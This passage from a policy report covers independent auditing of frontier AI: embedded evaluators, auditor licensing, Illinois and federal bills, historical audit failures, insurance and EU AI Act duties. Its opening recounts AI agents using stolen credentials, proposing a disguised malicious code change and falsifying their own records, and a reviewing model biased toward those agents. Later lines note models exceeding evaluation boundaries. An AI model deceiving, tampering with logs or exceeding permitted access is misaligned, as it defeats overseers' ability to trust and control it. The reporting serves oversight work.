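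Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts in six days, since many ran to millions of tokens. They had to give most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had accounted for about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. Its analysis contained mistakes and was often biased in favor of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed to make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators found no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out. Having another developer's model read the same transcripts would have helped, for the same reason that a second human reviewer should have a different background from the first. However, OpenAI might not have wanted a rival's model to see them.

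The investigators also list gaps in the evidence. They estimate that their transcripts captured a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the message board in the main week. Some agents had tried to falsify their own records, and more than 7 percent of the transcripts contained false entries. The false entries the investigators found were all small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out more skilful falsification.

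OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in the private version. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes.

A less visible pressure, the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, may matter more. The investigators acknowledge that they were conscious of this risk and that it affected "judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but a reader can't tell what a less cautious draft would have contained. The public still learned far more from this report than it could have from OpenAI's account alone, and the investigators were candid about the limits of their work.

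### Evaluators inside the company

The incidents of 2026 increased interest in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company for weeks or months. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic pledged to give such evaluators the same level of access as employees, and Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on 12 September. Two months later, OpenAI announced pilots with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than Altman's promise.

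For six weeks from early December, staff from Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, will review OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. They will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that this access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff members and can refuse any request for further access. It also sees the report before publication and can ask Transluce to remove non-public information.

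The most damaging condition bars Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. If Transluce found similar behaviour in an internal model, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report, but it could not tell the public. The committee is supposed to be independent of the company's executives, so this is a real safeguard, but Hugging Face or any other target would still depend on OpenAI's directors for a warning.

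Some evaluators have better terms. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain the conditions and limits of Apollo's work. Apollo also has more time, with six people at OpenAI for four months investigating whether models try to undermine the company's control over them or their successors. The right to disclose refusals discourages unreasonable refusals and stops readers from taking an evaluator's silence as a sign that it found no problems.

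One drawback of longer access is that evaluators who work alongside a company's staff for months may start to see things as the staff do. OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which should help a little. A bigger problem is that the company can end the arrangement. Transluce and OpenAI plan a more complete assessment in early 2027 but have not finalised the details, so Transluce will be writing its first report while it waits to hear how much access it will get for the second. Only a right of access that the company cannot withdraw would remove the pressure to please the company.

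### Many assurance firms, few frontier evaluators

The UK government counted 524 firms selling AI assurance in Britain in 2024 and valued the market at £1.01 billion, or about £1.9 million per firm. Only a small share are independent of the organisations whose systems they assess. A benefits agency that wanted its claims agent checked for bias or poor record-keeping could find a supplier, but might have trouble judging the supplier's quality.

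Far fewer organisations can assess a frontier model. METR took part in most of the outside work described above, and one of its employees, David Rein, carried out both the review at Anthropic and, with a colleague from Redwood, the one at OpenAI. The work requires people who understand how companies train models, how attackers break into computer systems and how large organisations hide problems from themselves. Developers want to hire many of the same people. Brundage and colleagues suggest that evaluators form consortia or subcontract when they lack a particular skill, which would make better use of existing experts but not increase their number.

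Evaluators also need to be able to contain the models they test. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had reported incidents in which its models acted beyond the intended boundaries of a cyber evaluation. The testers' configurations and controls partly caused the incidents. Even with skilled researchers, a small evaluator could cause the harm it is trying to measure if its network is badly isolated.

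### Should evaluation become a profession?

Anyone can call themselves an AI evaluator. The UK government wants to change this gradually, starting with a voluntary code of ethics and a framework of the skills that AI assurance requires. Brundage and colleagues propose a tiered accreditation programme with endorsements for specialities, so that a person qualified to audit a company's security would not automatically be qualified to assess biological risks. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group for organisations in the field, has published AEF-1, a standard for the minimum conditions under which evaluators should work. Transluce will use it to document the terms of its pilot.

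Supporters of making evaluation a licensed profession hope that evaluators would then worry about losing their licence as well as their next contract. An accountant who signs a false opinion can be barred from practising, and an evaluator who faced the same penalty would find it easier to refuse a client who wanted a more favourable report.

An obvious objection to examining evaluators is that their subject changes too fast. Models solved UK AISI's hardest cyber test within a few months, so a qualification based on last year's methods could certify people in outdated tests. Brundage and colleagues share some of this concern, warning that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". Entry requirements could also exclude the academics and civil society groups most likely to notice everyday harms, which the Center for Democracy and Technology fears a badly designed system would miss.

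These objections apply most strongly to technical examinations. Rules about conduct are likely to last longer, because whatever tests an evaluator runs, it will need to disclose conflicts of interest, protect secrets and report restrictions on its work. It makes sense to standardise those rules now and leave technical qualifications until evaluators agree more about which methods work.

### An early trial of a standard method

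A profession also needs a method that different people can apply in the same way. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed one for AI systems in general. They argue that existing tools tend to examine either an AI system's results or the process that produced it, focus on technical staff, and give assessors too little practical guidance. Few of these tools come with evidence that they work.

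Their method has four parts:

- a matrix showing who is responsible for what at each stage of a system's life;
- interview questions for each group involved;
- a rubric for scoring the system against good practice;
- a template for the final report, based on those used in accounting.

For the claims agent, an assessor would first establish who was supposed to make decisions such as whether the agent could write to claimants unsupervised. The assessor would then interview managers, the integrator's engineers, caseworkers and some claimants, and compare their answers with the agent's data and test results. After scoring this evidence against the rubric, the assessor would recommend improvements in the report. If the caseworkers had never heard of a safeguard that the managers described, the assessor would have found a problem that a test of the model alone would miss.

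Kim and colleagues tried the method on a large private company's tool for tagging business documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance. They report early evidence that the method is usable in different organisations and finds problems specific to each system. The trials also showed that assessors need some flexibility and that the timing of an assessment matters.

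This evidence is encouraging but thin. The people who designed the method also ran both trials, so it is unclear whether an ordinary assessor would find the same problems. A better test would be to have two assessors evaluate the same system separately, because a standard method should lead them to similar conclusions. Kim and colleagues accept that the method needs larger and longer studies and do not claim to have shown that a better process causes better results.

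The method also can't make up for missing information about the underlying model. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company that builds on a frontier model is fully credible only if someone has audited the model too.

### Researchers who test without an invitation

Some useful evaluations come from researchers whom no company has invited. They can use only the public product, but they choose their own questions and need nobody's approval to publish. However, a company's terms of service may forbid attempts to defeat its safeguards, so it can close a researcher's account in the middle of a study. In the United States, researchers may also worry about being sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, because it is unclear how the law applies to tricking a model into misbehaving. A university's lawyers may stop a project over that uncertainty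 even if no company would have sued.

Brundage and colleagues recommend "targeted safe harbors", which would protect researchers who act in good faith and follow established best practices. They want to exclude people who cause harm and then call it research. The details would be difficult because a criminal and a researcher may type the same words into a chatbot and differ only in what they do with the answer. A reasonable safe harbor might require researchers to avoid other people's data, report serious flaws privately and give the company a set time to fix them before publication.

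A safe harbour would not give these researchers access to an unreleased model or a company's records. But many flaws can be found without that access, including the claims agent's vulnerability to instructions hidden in documents. A researcher who found that flaw could warn the developer, the integrator and the benefits agency at the same time.

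## Who licenses, appoints and pays private auditors

Auditors can see company records that uninvited researchers cannot, but usually because the company chose them and agreed to pay them. A government that wants trustworthy audits has to decide who may work as an auditor, who matches auditors to companies and who pays them. Most rules so far leave the company to choose and pay its auditor, and some do not specify who qualifies.

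### The December deadline

On 3 December 2026, the White House's Super Intelligence Force met the six companies that had signed the September accord and agreed dates for carrying it out. The White House published the terms on X, and Reuters quoted its statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December 2026, each company will set up an internal team and engage an outside auditor, both to "monitor model safety", and will announce how it plans to introduce its internal controls. Minimum standards for those controls must be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

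Under these dates, each company will hire its auditor up to a month before the standards exist. An early start could be useful if the auditor criticises the drafts, but an auditor that helps write a company's standards will find it harder to say later that they were too weak.

The auditor's job has also become less clear since September. The accord called for an external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the company's controls work, as Mascellino reported. Under the December statement, the auditor monitors the safety of models, which takes different skills. A firm that is good at checking procedures may not know how to tell whether a model is hiding its abilities.

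The pledges are still voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). A company could therefore meet the deadline by signing a contract on December 31.

Some auditors are unhappy too. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) argues that the accord needs rules for auditors, partly because careless firms will otherwise undercut careful ones. Avani Desai, who runs the cybersecurity assessment firm Schellman, sees a "giant loophole" and asks who will audit the auditors (Desai, 2026, in *Schellman CEO*). Schellman sells accredited AI assurance services, so it would gain from rules that favoured accredited firms. But the point about undercutting is right, because a developer that can hire anyone may choose a firm that wants three weeks and a slide presentation over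 one that wants three months and full access to the records.

### How a market in regulators would work

Licensing is the usual remedy for this problem. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed an ambitious form of it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They think governments lack the speed and technical knowledge to write good rules for AI, while companies that regulate themselves are accountable to nobody. They would require AI companies to buy oversight from government-licensed private regulators, which would compete for the companies' business.

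In a hypothetical example, a legislature decides that no released model may give a person with basic laboratory training serious help in making a dangerous pathogen, but it doesn't specify which tests to use. Private organisations apply for a licence by showing that they have the expertise, the independence and a workable method. One might run trials with volunteers, while another might have biologists grade the model's plans and a separate team attack its safeguards. A developer chooses and pays one of the licensed bodies and gives it access to the developer's systems. The body tests the model, asks for changes and grants or refuses a certificate. Officials supervise the handful of licensed bodies and withdraw the licence of any that approves models it should have failed.

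Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for this approach, calls the licensed body an independent verification organisation (IVO). In Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, unlike in Hadfield and Clark's version, verification is voluntary for the developer. A company that passes gets a seal of approval, which it loses if its model later falls below the standard. A state can make the seal more attractive by giving companies that hold it some protection from lawsuits.

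A developer that expects to fail can stay out of a voluntary scheme, so the reward for joining has to be large. Legal protection is probably the only reward big enough to interest every leading developer, but it also makes certification mistakes more harmful. If an IVO wrongly certifies a model that then helps a criminal shut down a hospital's computers, the patients could lose their case against the developer because the IVO, which the developer paid, had said the developer was careful.

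The strongest argument for IVOs is that they can change their tests without waiting for a new law, which matters because models can beat a government's hardest cyber test soon after it is built. Speakers at a workshop that Fathom held in Paris in February 2026 complained that evaluators typically try a system on a handful of prompts, although some failures appear only after hundreds of exchanges. A statute requiring such short tests would have been out of date almost immediately.

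But Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*, an account of the workshop, concedes that the market "has not yet materialized at scale". Companies ask for little independent assurance, and investors are wary of funding firms that would sell it, so the competition that is supposed to improve standards hardly exists yet.

### What Illinois requires

Illinois has the first American law that requires outside audits of frontier developers, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, every large frontier developer must hire an independent third party once a year to check its compliance. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, explains that a company that becomes large later has 90 days to comply. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have technical expertise in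 the safety of frontier models. It must have access to all the material it needs and must follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules.

Financial auditors work under much tighter rules. After the Enron scandal, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred accountants from selling many other services to the companies they audit and required the lead partner on each audit to rotate off after five years. It made independent directors, instead of executives, responsible for appointing and paying the auditor. It also created a public board to inspect audit firms. Illinois has no equivalent board, and there are no "generally accepted" standards for auditing frontier AI yet.

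Lawyers disagree about how much the audit covers. Levi and colleagues read the law as requiring the auditor to check compliance with all the developer's duties under it. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes a narrower check, covering only the duty to publish and follow a safety framework. On either reading, the auditor also assesses the company's internal controls and recommends improvements.

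The audit does not assess the quality of the framework. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that several developers publish vague promises, such as saying they "may" seek outside advice. A company cannot break a promise like that, so it will pass the audit. The center wants other states to set standards for the frameworks themselves.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer may redact whatever it considers necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law, and must describe its reasons as far as those concerns allow. It must keep the full report for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterwards,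 but DLA Piper finds nothing in the law that gives any state body an explicit right to read it.

An auditor might discover that dozens of contractors can copy an unreleased model. The company has a good reason to redact this from the public report, because attackers could use it. The law lets the company send the same redacted copy to the attorney general, even though that reason doesn't apply there. The attorney general might be able to get the full report during a lawsuit, but the evidence needed to justify the lawsuit could be in the redacted paragraph. The state could solve this fairly easily by reading the full report in confidence, as bank supervisors do with sensitive records.

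NetChoice and other technology trade groups opposed the law, saying that audits were premature because there were no certified auditors, methods or agreed standards. These were lacking, but developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and firms are unlikely to train auditors for a service that nobody has to buy. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill. New York's legislature had earlier passed a similar requirement, but it was dropped from the RAISE Act after months of negotiation in which the industry had a lot of influence.

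### What the FRONTIER Act would add

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026 as H.R. 9925, would combine ordinary audits with licensed IVOs and set duties by developer size. Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to file transparency and incident reports. "Large" developers, defined by thresholds of $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years, would also need a published safety framework and an annual independent audit. "Very large" developers, for which the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion, would also have to retain a licensed IVO for continuing assessment. About five companies would qualify as "very large."

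The IVOs would report to federal officials as well as to their clients. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Department, which could restrict the model. This is a big improvement on Illinois, where the auditor's findings reach the state through the developer. But an IVO that made such a referral could lose one of only five possible clients.

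The bill seems designed to catch trouble of this kind, since it would require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to report every year on whether the audit industry is still independent of the companies it audits. But the July bill provided no money for the new Commerce official who would run the scheme. Without staff, that official could issue licences but could not check whether the licence holders do their work properly.

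*What They're Saying*, a collection of reactions to the bill from the office of Lori Trahan, one of its two main sponsors, includes some criticism as well as praise. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which works on AI auditing, wanted clearer audit provisions. It also wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready, because the July bill would have displaced Illinois's audit rule. A later revision of the bill keeps stronger state laws in force.

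| Arrangement | Who approves the auditor | What an audit or certificate does for the company | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Nobody; the law sets general requirements for independence and skill | Fulfils a legal duty; penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | Audits begin in 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Federal government, for the IVOs that assess very large developers | Fulfils a legal duty | Bill, since revised |
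| Connecticut pilot | State consumer-protection department, which may approve up to five IVOs | Helps the company in court without fully shielding it | Enacted in spring 2026 |
| California SB 813 | State attorney general | Would have given a shield from tort liability, the duty to pay for harm | Failed in 2026 |
| White House accord | Nobody | Keeps a voluntary promise | Companies to hire auditors by 31 December |

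Virginia has told a state commission to study the IVO model as well. In all the arrangements in the table, the company would normally choose and pay its own auditor or verifier.

### The objection that developers would hire their own referees

AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, which the Institute for Law and AI has republished, treats this as the main design flaw in the IVO proposals. An IVO earns money when developers choose it. If developers prefer easier certification, a strict IVO will lose business to a lenient one, even if everyone at both is honest. This objection concerns how IVOs earn money and is not necessarily a reason to reject the rest of the FRONTIER Act. Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the same institute, called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

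Advocates of IVOs reply that a lenient IVO would lose its licence, since Fathom's scheme removes any verifier that fails to stay independent of the industry. They also argue that competition would raise standards. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes".

It is hard to hold a verifier to account for outcomes that almost never happen. If an IVO wrongly approves a model that has a 1 percent chance each year of contributing to a catastrophe, the model has about a 90 percent chance of going ten years without contributing to one (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). During that time, the IVO's record will look as good as the strictest IVO's. Officials will have to check verifiers' work directly to find out which ones are lenient.

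Competition among independent verification organizations (IVOs) rewards whatever the developers hiring them want. A developer might want a strict certificate if its customers knew how IVOs differed and cared about it. A bank's security department might know and care, but a benefits agency buying an AI agent to handle claims probably has nobody who could rank five verifiers of frontier models, and would ask only whether the model was certified.

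### Credit ratings before 2008

Governments have tried similar arrangements in other industries, which provide evidence on the effects of competition between private auditors. Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American regulators recognised a small number of agencies and used their ratings in rules on what banks and funds could hold. The company that issued a bond chose the agency and paid for the rating. A bank selling bonds backed by mortgages could ask several agencies for a preliminary view and hire the most generous.

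The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found in 2011 that Moody's had given its highest grade to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006. Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of those securities.

How credit rating agencies were paid only partly explains their mistakes. They also relied on models that badly underestimated the chance of house prices falling across the whole country, and an agency paid by investors might have made the same mistake. An earlier episode helps separate the effect of payment. In the early 1970s, Moody's already charged bond issuers while Standard & Poor's (S&P) still charged investors, and S&P gave lower ratings on the same bonds. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) found that S&P's ratings rose to match Moody's after S&P began charging issuers in 1974.

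Becker and Milbourn found in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011) that when a third credit rating agency, Fitch, gained market share from the mid-1990s, the two older agencies gave more generous ratings, and the ratings became worse at predicting which companies would default. This is about as close as existing evidence comes to a test of the IVO advocates' claim, and it is evidence against that claim. A defender of IVOs could fairly answer that regulators hardly supervised the rating agencies before 2008. Strict supervision would then be essential to the scheme, and the FRONTIER Act as introduced did not fund it.

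In 2010 the US Senate voted for a public board that would assign credit rating agencies to certain new securities. The final law replaced this with a study, and nobody has introduced the assignment system. The agencies and many issuers preferred to let issuers keep choosing their agency, and AI developers will probably want to choose their auditors too.

### The breast implants that nobody tested

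In the European Union, the manufacturer of a high-risk medical device must get a certificate from a notified body, a private organisation that a national government has designated to assess such devices. The manufacturer can choose a notified body from any member state and pays for the assessment. Notified bodies are very similar to independent verification organisations (IVOs).

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made breast implants and hired TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, to assess them. PIP then filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its documents. TÜV Rheinland checked PIP's quality system and paperwork but did not test the implants. It also announced its inspections in advance, which gave PIP staff time to hide the industrial gel. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after reports that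 unusual numbers of implants were rupturing. By then, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had PIP implants.

There is no good evidence that TÜV Rheinland was lenient with PIP to keep its fee. PIP deceived it, and a court convicted PIP's founder of fraud. The problem was that TÜV Rheinland could do its job as a notified body, as everyone then understood it, without examining the product. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices, although they had to act on signs that something was wrong. In 2021 a French appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

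Letting manufacturers choose their notified body also caused problems elsewhere in the system. In 2012 reporters from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* posed as the makers of a dangerous hip implant and found a notified body willing to approve it. The EU has since tightened its rules, and notified bodies must now make an unannounced visit to each manufacturer of such devices at least once every five years.

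The Illinois audit could go wrong as PIP's did, because an auditor could spend weeks comparing a company's records with its framework without ever testing a model. A developer that knew the date of the visit could also tidy its records beforehand. An AI company's logs are easier to check without warning than a factory's chemical store, provided the auditor has standing access to the logs.

### What happened when plants could not choose their auditors

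The best direct evidence on how to pay auditors comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Its regulator required many polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the regulator. The plants chose the auditors and paid them. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system and published the results in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (2013).

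The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half, picked at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund, at a fixed rate meant to cover the cost of doing the work properly. Other technical staff then returned to some of these plants without warning and repeated the measurements, a procedure called a back-check. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the back-checks.

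Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), when the true figure was 59 percent. Suspiciously many of their readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant had met the standard.

Average pollution from the plants also fell by a modest 0.21 standard deviations. The worst polluters made the largest reductions. They faced the greatest risk from an honest report, because the regulator could close them.

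Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new rules. This makes it hard to blame the false reports on a few dishonest people, and it suggests that screening auditors for good character before licensing them would not do much by itself.

The researchers introduced random assignment, back-checks and better pay together, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the improvement. The auditors' job was also easier than auditing AI, because a probe can measure a chimney's emissions against a legal limit, while experts still disagree about how to tell whether a model is dangerous.

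Random assignment would be the hardest part to copy. Few organisations can audit a frontier developer, and each needs time to learn how a company works and to satisfy its security staff. With three qualified auditors and five developers, a lottery would not be very random. A public body could still choose the auditor and replace it every few years.

Paying auditors centrally looks much easier. Illinois already lets its emergency management agency charge large developers proportional fees to cover the cost of administering the law. A similar fee could pay for the audits. The industry would still fund the auditors, but no single company could cut off their pay.

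Back-checks may work better for AI than for pollution. A plant's emissions change from hour to hour, so an auditor and a back-checker can get different readings even when both are honest. But a developer can save an exact copy of a model, so a second team can run the same tests on it months later.

### How large a penalty would have to be

The reasons for combining these measures become clearer with some arithmetic. All the figures here are illustrative. A developer pays its auditor $5 million a year. The auditor finds a serious fault and believes that reporting it would create a 50 percent chance of losing the next five years' work. The expected cost of honesty is:

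0.50 × 5 × $5 million = $12.5 million

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that anyone would discover a false report. If the auditor cared only about money, the penalty *P* would have to be large enough that:

0.10 × *P* > $12.5 million, so *P* > $125 million

The penalties in the Illinois law fall on developers, and the maximum for a first violation is $1 million. Losing a licence would hurt an auditor more. An auditor with five clients paying the same fee would lose $125 million of income over five years, which only just reaches the threshold. A fine of that size might be impossible to collect from a small evaluation firm, which would go bankrupt first. Standard & Poor's could afford to pay $1.375 billion in 2015 to settle claims over its ratings from before the financial crisis, but it is one of the world's largest rating agencies.

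Reducing the required penalty is more practical. Back-checks do this by raising the chance of discovery, and public appointment with central payment does it by lowering the chance of losing work. The table shows the result if the chance of discovery rises to 50 percent and the chance of losing work falls to 5 percent.

| Chance of losing five years' work after an honest report | Chance that someone discovers a false report | Penalty needed |
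|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | More than $125 million |
| 50% | 50% | More than $25 million |
| 5% | 10% | More than $12.5 million |
| 5% | 50% | More than $2.5 million |

Most auditors would not sign a report they knew to be false, even if they would profit from it. Their financial incentives are more worrying in small matters of judgement, such as whether to call a weakness "significant" or spend another week looking for one. An auditor can decide these in the client's favour without feeling dishonest, and is unlikely to be caught.

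Employees can also raise the chance of discovery, because they know what the auditor was not shown. SB 315 protects those who report violations. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the June discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, put whistleblower protections in the same part of the bill as independent verification. The version introduced in July left them out, which was a mistake, because protecting whistleblowers costs far less than auditing a company twice.

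### Compulsory insurance as an alternative

The essay in AI Frontiers would solve the referee problem differently, by requiring developers to carry liability insurance. Before agreeing to cover a developer, an insurer would examine it, set a price and perhaps insist on changes. Because the insurer would have to pay claims for any damage, it would have a reason to be strict that an auditor may lack.

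Suppose an insurer charges a developer $5 million a year for $1 billion of cover, and its engineers find a fault that adds one percentage point to the annual chance of a total loss. Ignoring the fault would cost the insurer an expected $10 million a year, twice the premium. The insurer therefore has a good reason to demand a repair even if nobody would catch it lying.

Insurers have sometimes used inspections well. Since the nineteenth century the Hartford Steam Boiler company has sent engineers to inspect the boilers it insures, and the nuclear industry's insurer gave American power companies a financial reason to take their peer inspections seriously. But the insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers often reduce risk much less than their admirers suppose. Inspecting a client is expensive, and an insurer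 may find it cheaper to raise the premium, limit the cover or pass the risk to another insurer.

Developers would also choose their own insurers, who could compete by offering easy terms. Insurers have more reason than auditors to resist doing so because they lose money on bad risks, but those losses may come years after their salespeople collect their bonuses. The scheme also depends on courts holding developers liable for harm, because otherwise insurers have nothing to pay.

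Catastrophic risk is the hardest risk for an insurer to price. If a disaster would cost $100 billion, the expected loss is $100 million a year at an annual probability of 1 in 1,000, but only $10 million at 1 in 10,000. An insurer can't learn from experience which probability is right, because it would take about 3,000 years of operation without a disaster to be 95 percent confident that the annual probability was below 1 in 1,000. Five developers operating at the same time would need 600 years to build that record, and their models would be very different within the first two years.

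Losses could also arrive all at once, because a single flaw in a popular model could harm thousands of customers. House fires in different cities, by contrast, are mostly independent, so an insurer that covers thousands of houses can predict its total claims fairly well. In late 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI from some ordinary business policies, which suggests that they were reluctant to take on this kind of risk.

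An insurer's incentives also weaken once losses exceed what it can pay. An insurer with $10 billion can lose no more than that in a $100 billion disaster, so it has no financial reason to care about the other $90 billion. If the disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the insurer's expected loss is $10 million a year instead of the full $100 million, so it will spend too little on preventing the worst outcomes.

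The United States dealt with this problem in nuclear power through the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each plant's operator now buys about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, all the operators share the extra up to a total of roughly $16 billion, and beyond that Congress would have to decide who pays. This gives every operator a stake in the others' safety. Five AI developers could form a similar pool, though it would be much smaller than the one nearly a hundred reactors support.

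Insurance therefore suits losses from a few million dollars to a few billion, such as those from a break-in by an agent that has escaped from a test. Insurers will see enough of these losses to learn from them. For rarer and larger disasters, a compulsory policy would bring in some money and extra scrutiny, but the premium would not reliably measure the danger.

Insurers could also work with IVOs. Fathom lists insurance cover among the rewards that might persuade a developer to seek verification. If the insurer chose the verifier, the verifier would be working for a company that loses money when a fault is missed. But the public would bear most of the loss above the policy limit, so a public body has the best claim to appoint auditors for catastrophic risk.

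## What integrators and deployers are responsible for

Most AI product failures will be much less serious than a catastrophe, and an audit of the frontier developer would miss many of them. If the claims agent wrongly denies someone rent support, the cause may be a permission the integrator granted or a warning the agency ignored.

### How a model becomes a product

*General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, describes models as building blocks that become AI systems once a company adds other components, such as a user interface. The integrator and the agency made six additions to turn a general model into the claims agent.

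| Addition | In the claims agent | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The eligibility rules and directions for applying them | The agent repeats one badly worded rule thousands of times |
| Private data | Case files and claimants' papers | The agent leaks data or obeys instructions hidden in a document |
| Tools | Connections to the case system and the letter service | A wrong answer becomes a wrong action |
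| Permissions | The right to send letters and close incomplete claims | Nobody notices a mistake until a claimant complains |
| Fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) | Training on past decision letters | The model loses some safeguards or copies old prejudices |
| Human review | A caseworker approves each payment or refusal | The caseworker approves without reading |

Fine-tuning a model on harmless, commonly used data can weaken its safety behaviour, according to research cited in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025). An integrator could do this by accident while teaching the claims agent to write politer letters, and might not notice unless it repeated the developer's safety tests.

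Only the developer can change how it trains the original model, protect the master copy of a closed model's weights, or spot an attack that affects many customers at once. Only the integrator and the agency can decide what the agent may do with a claim, and only the agency can give caseworkers enough time to check the agent's work.

Many risks need work from everyone. For example, the developer can make the model less likely to obey instructions hidden in documents, and the integrator can make sure that an agent that does obey them still can't change a claimant's bank details. The agency can have a caseworker check any unusual payment.

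### Duties under the EU AI Act

The Act gives most duties to "providers", the companies that put a model or system on the market under their own name. In Europe, the developer would be the provider of the model, the integrator would be the provider of the claims agent, and the agency would be the agent's deployer. The claims agent would count as high-risk because the Act lists decisions about eligibility for public benefits as a high-risk use.

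The developer must give integrators enough documentation to understand the model's abilities and limits. The integrator must manage the system's risks, test it, document it, design it for human oversight and monitor it after sale. The amended text of the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* also requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the integrator will get.

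Article 25 also makes another firm the legal provider of a high-risk system if that firm puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or turns a system that was not high-risk into one that is. If the agency bought a general office assistant and set it up to decide claims, it would become the provider and take on all the integrator's duties.

The original provider must then help the new one. Under amendments that took effect in July 2026, this help includes technical documentation, known failure modes and access for testing. The original provider doesn't have to give any of it if it has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, and many suppliers will presumably add that statement to their terms. As the Article is worded, the exemption does not cover the separate duty to make a written agreement, so a developer that supplies the model for a high-risk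 product should still have to make one. The text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) adds fines for breaching either duty.

A deployer has its own list of duties in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*. The agency must:

- follow the integrator's instructions for use;
- give oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it;
- check that the data it controls is relevant and representative;
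- monitor the system, and suspend it and tell the integrator and the authorities if it may present a risk;
- keep the logs it controls for at least six months;
- tell claimants that it uses the system in decisions about them.

A public authority must not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU's register. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisational chart does not prove oversight. A deployer needs to be able to name the reviewer, say what triggers an intervention and show what happened when the system went wrong.

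### The dates after the 2026 amendments

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national arrangements for assessing products were late (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, Official Journal of the European Union, 2026).

| Duties | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' documentation for integrators | 2 August 2025 for new models | Unchanged |
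| High-risk uses on the Act's list, including benefits decisions | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities, if already in use when the rules start | 2 August 2030 at the latest | Unchanged |

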